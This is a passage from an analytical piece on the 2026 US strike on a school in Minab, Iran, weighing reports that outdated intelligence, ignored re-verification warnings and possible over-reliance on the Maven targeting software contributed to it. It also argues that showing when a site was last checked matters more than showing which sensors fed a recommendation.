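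The public accounts mostly describe a failure to check outdated information instead. The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its site had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the early inquiry still didn't know why the military had used the outdated information or who had failed to check it.

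The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development software. In a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, an official said the failures went back years and involved several layers.

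Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the school strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review listed over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

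The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its investigation. The findings went to US Central Command in April, but the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was still no final public account. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon hadn't released its findings by 26 November.

No public finding identifies an untraceable fusion network as a cause of the strike, and the leaked accounts don't describe one. Over-reliance is a different problem, because people can rely too much even on a system whose every step they can inspect, such as an outdated list of targets.

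Showing how much each sensor contributed to the output probably wouldn't have helped, since a large contribution from satellite images doesn't show that the images are old. The date of the last check on the site would have been more useful. Semafor notes that reviewers who didn't compare current satellite photos with older ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military. But if CNN's sources are right, the software warned that the intelligence was out of date, and officials went ahead anyway.
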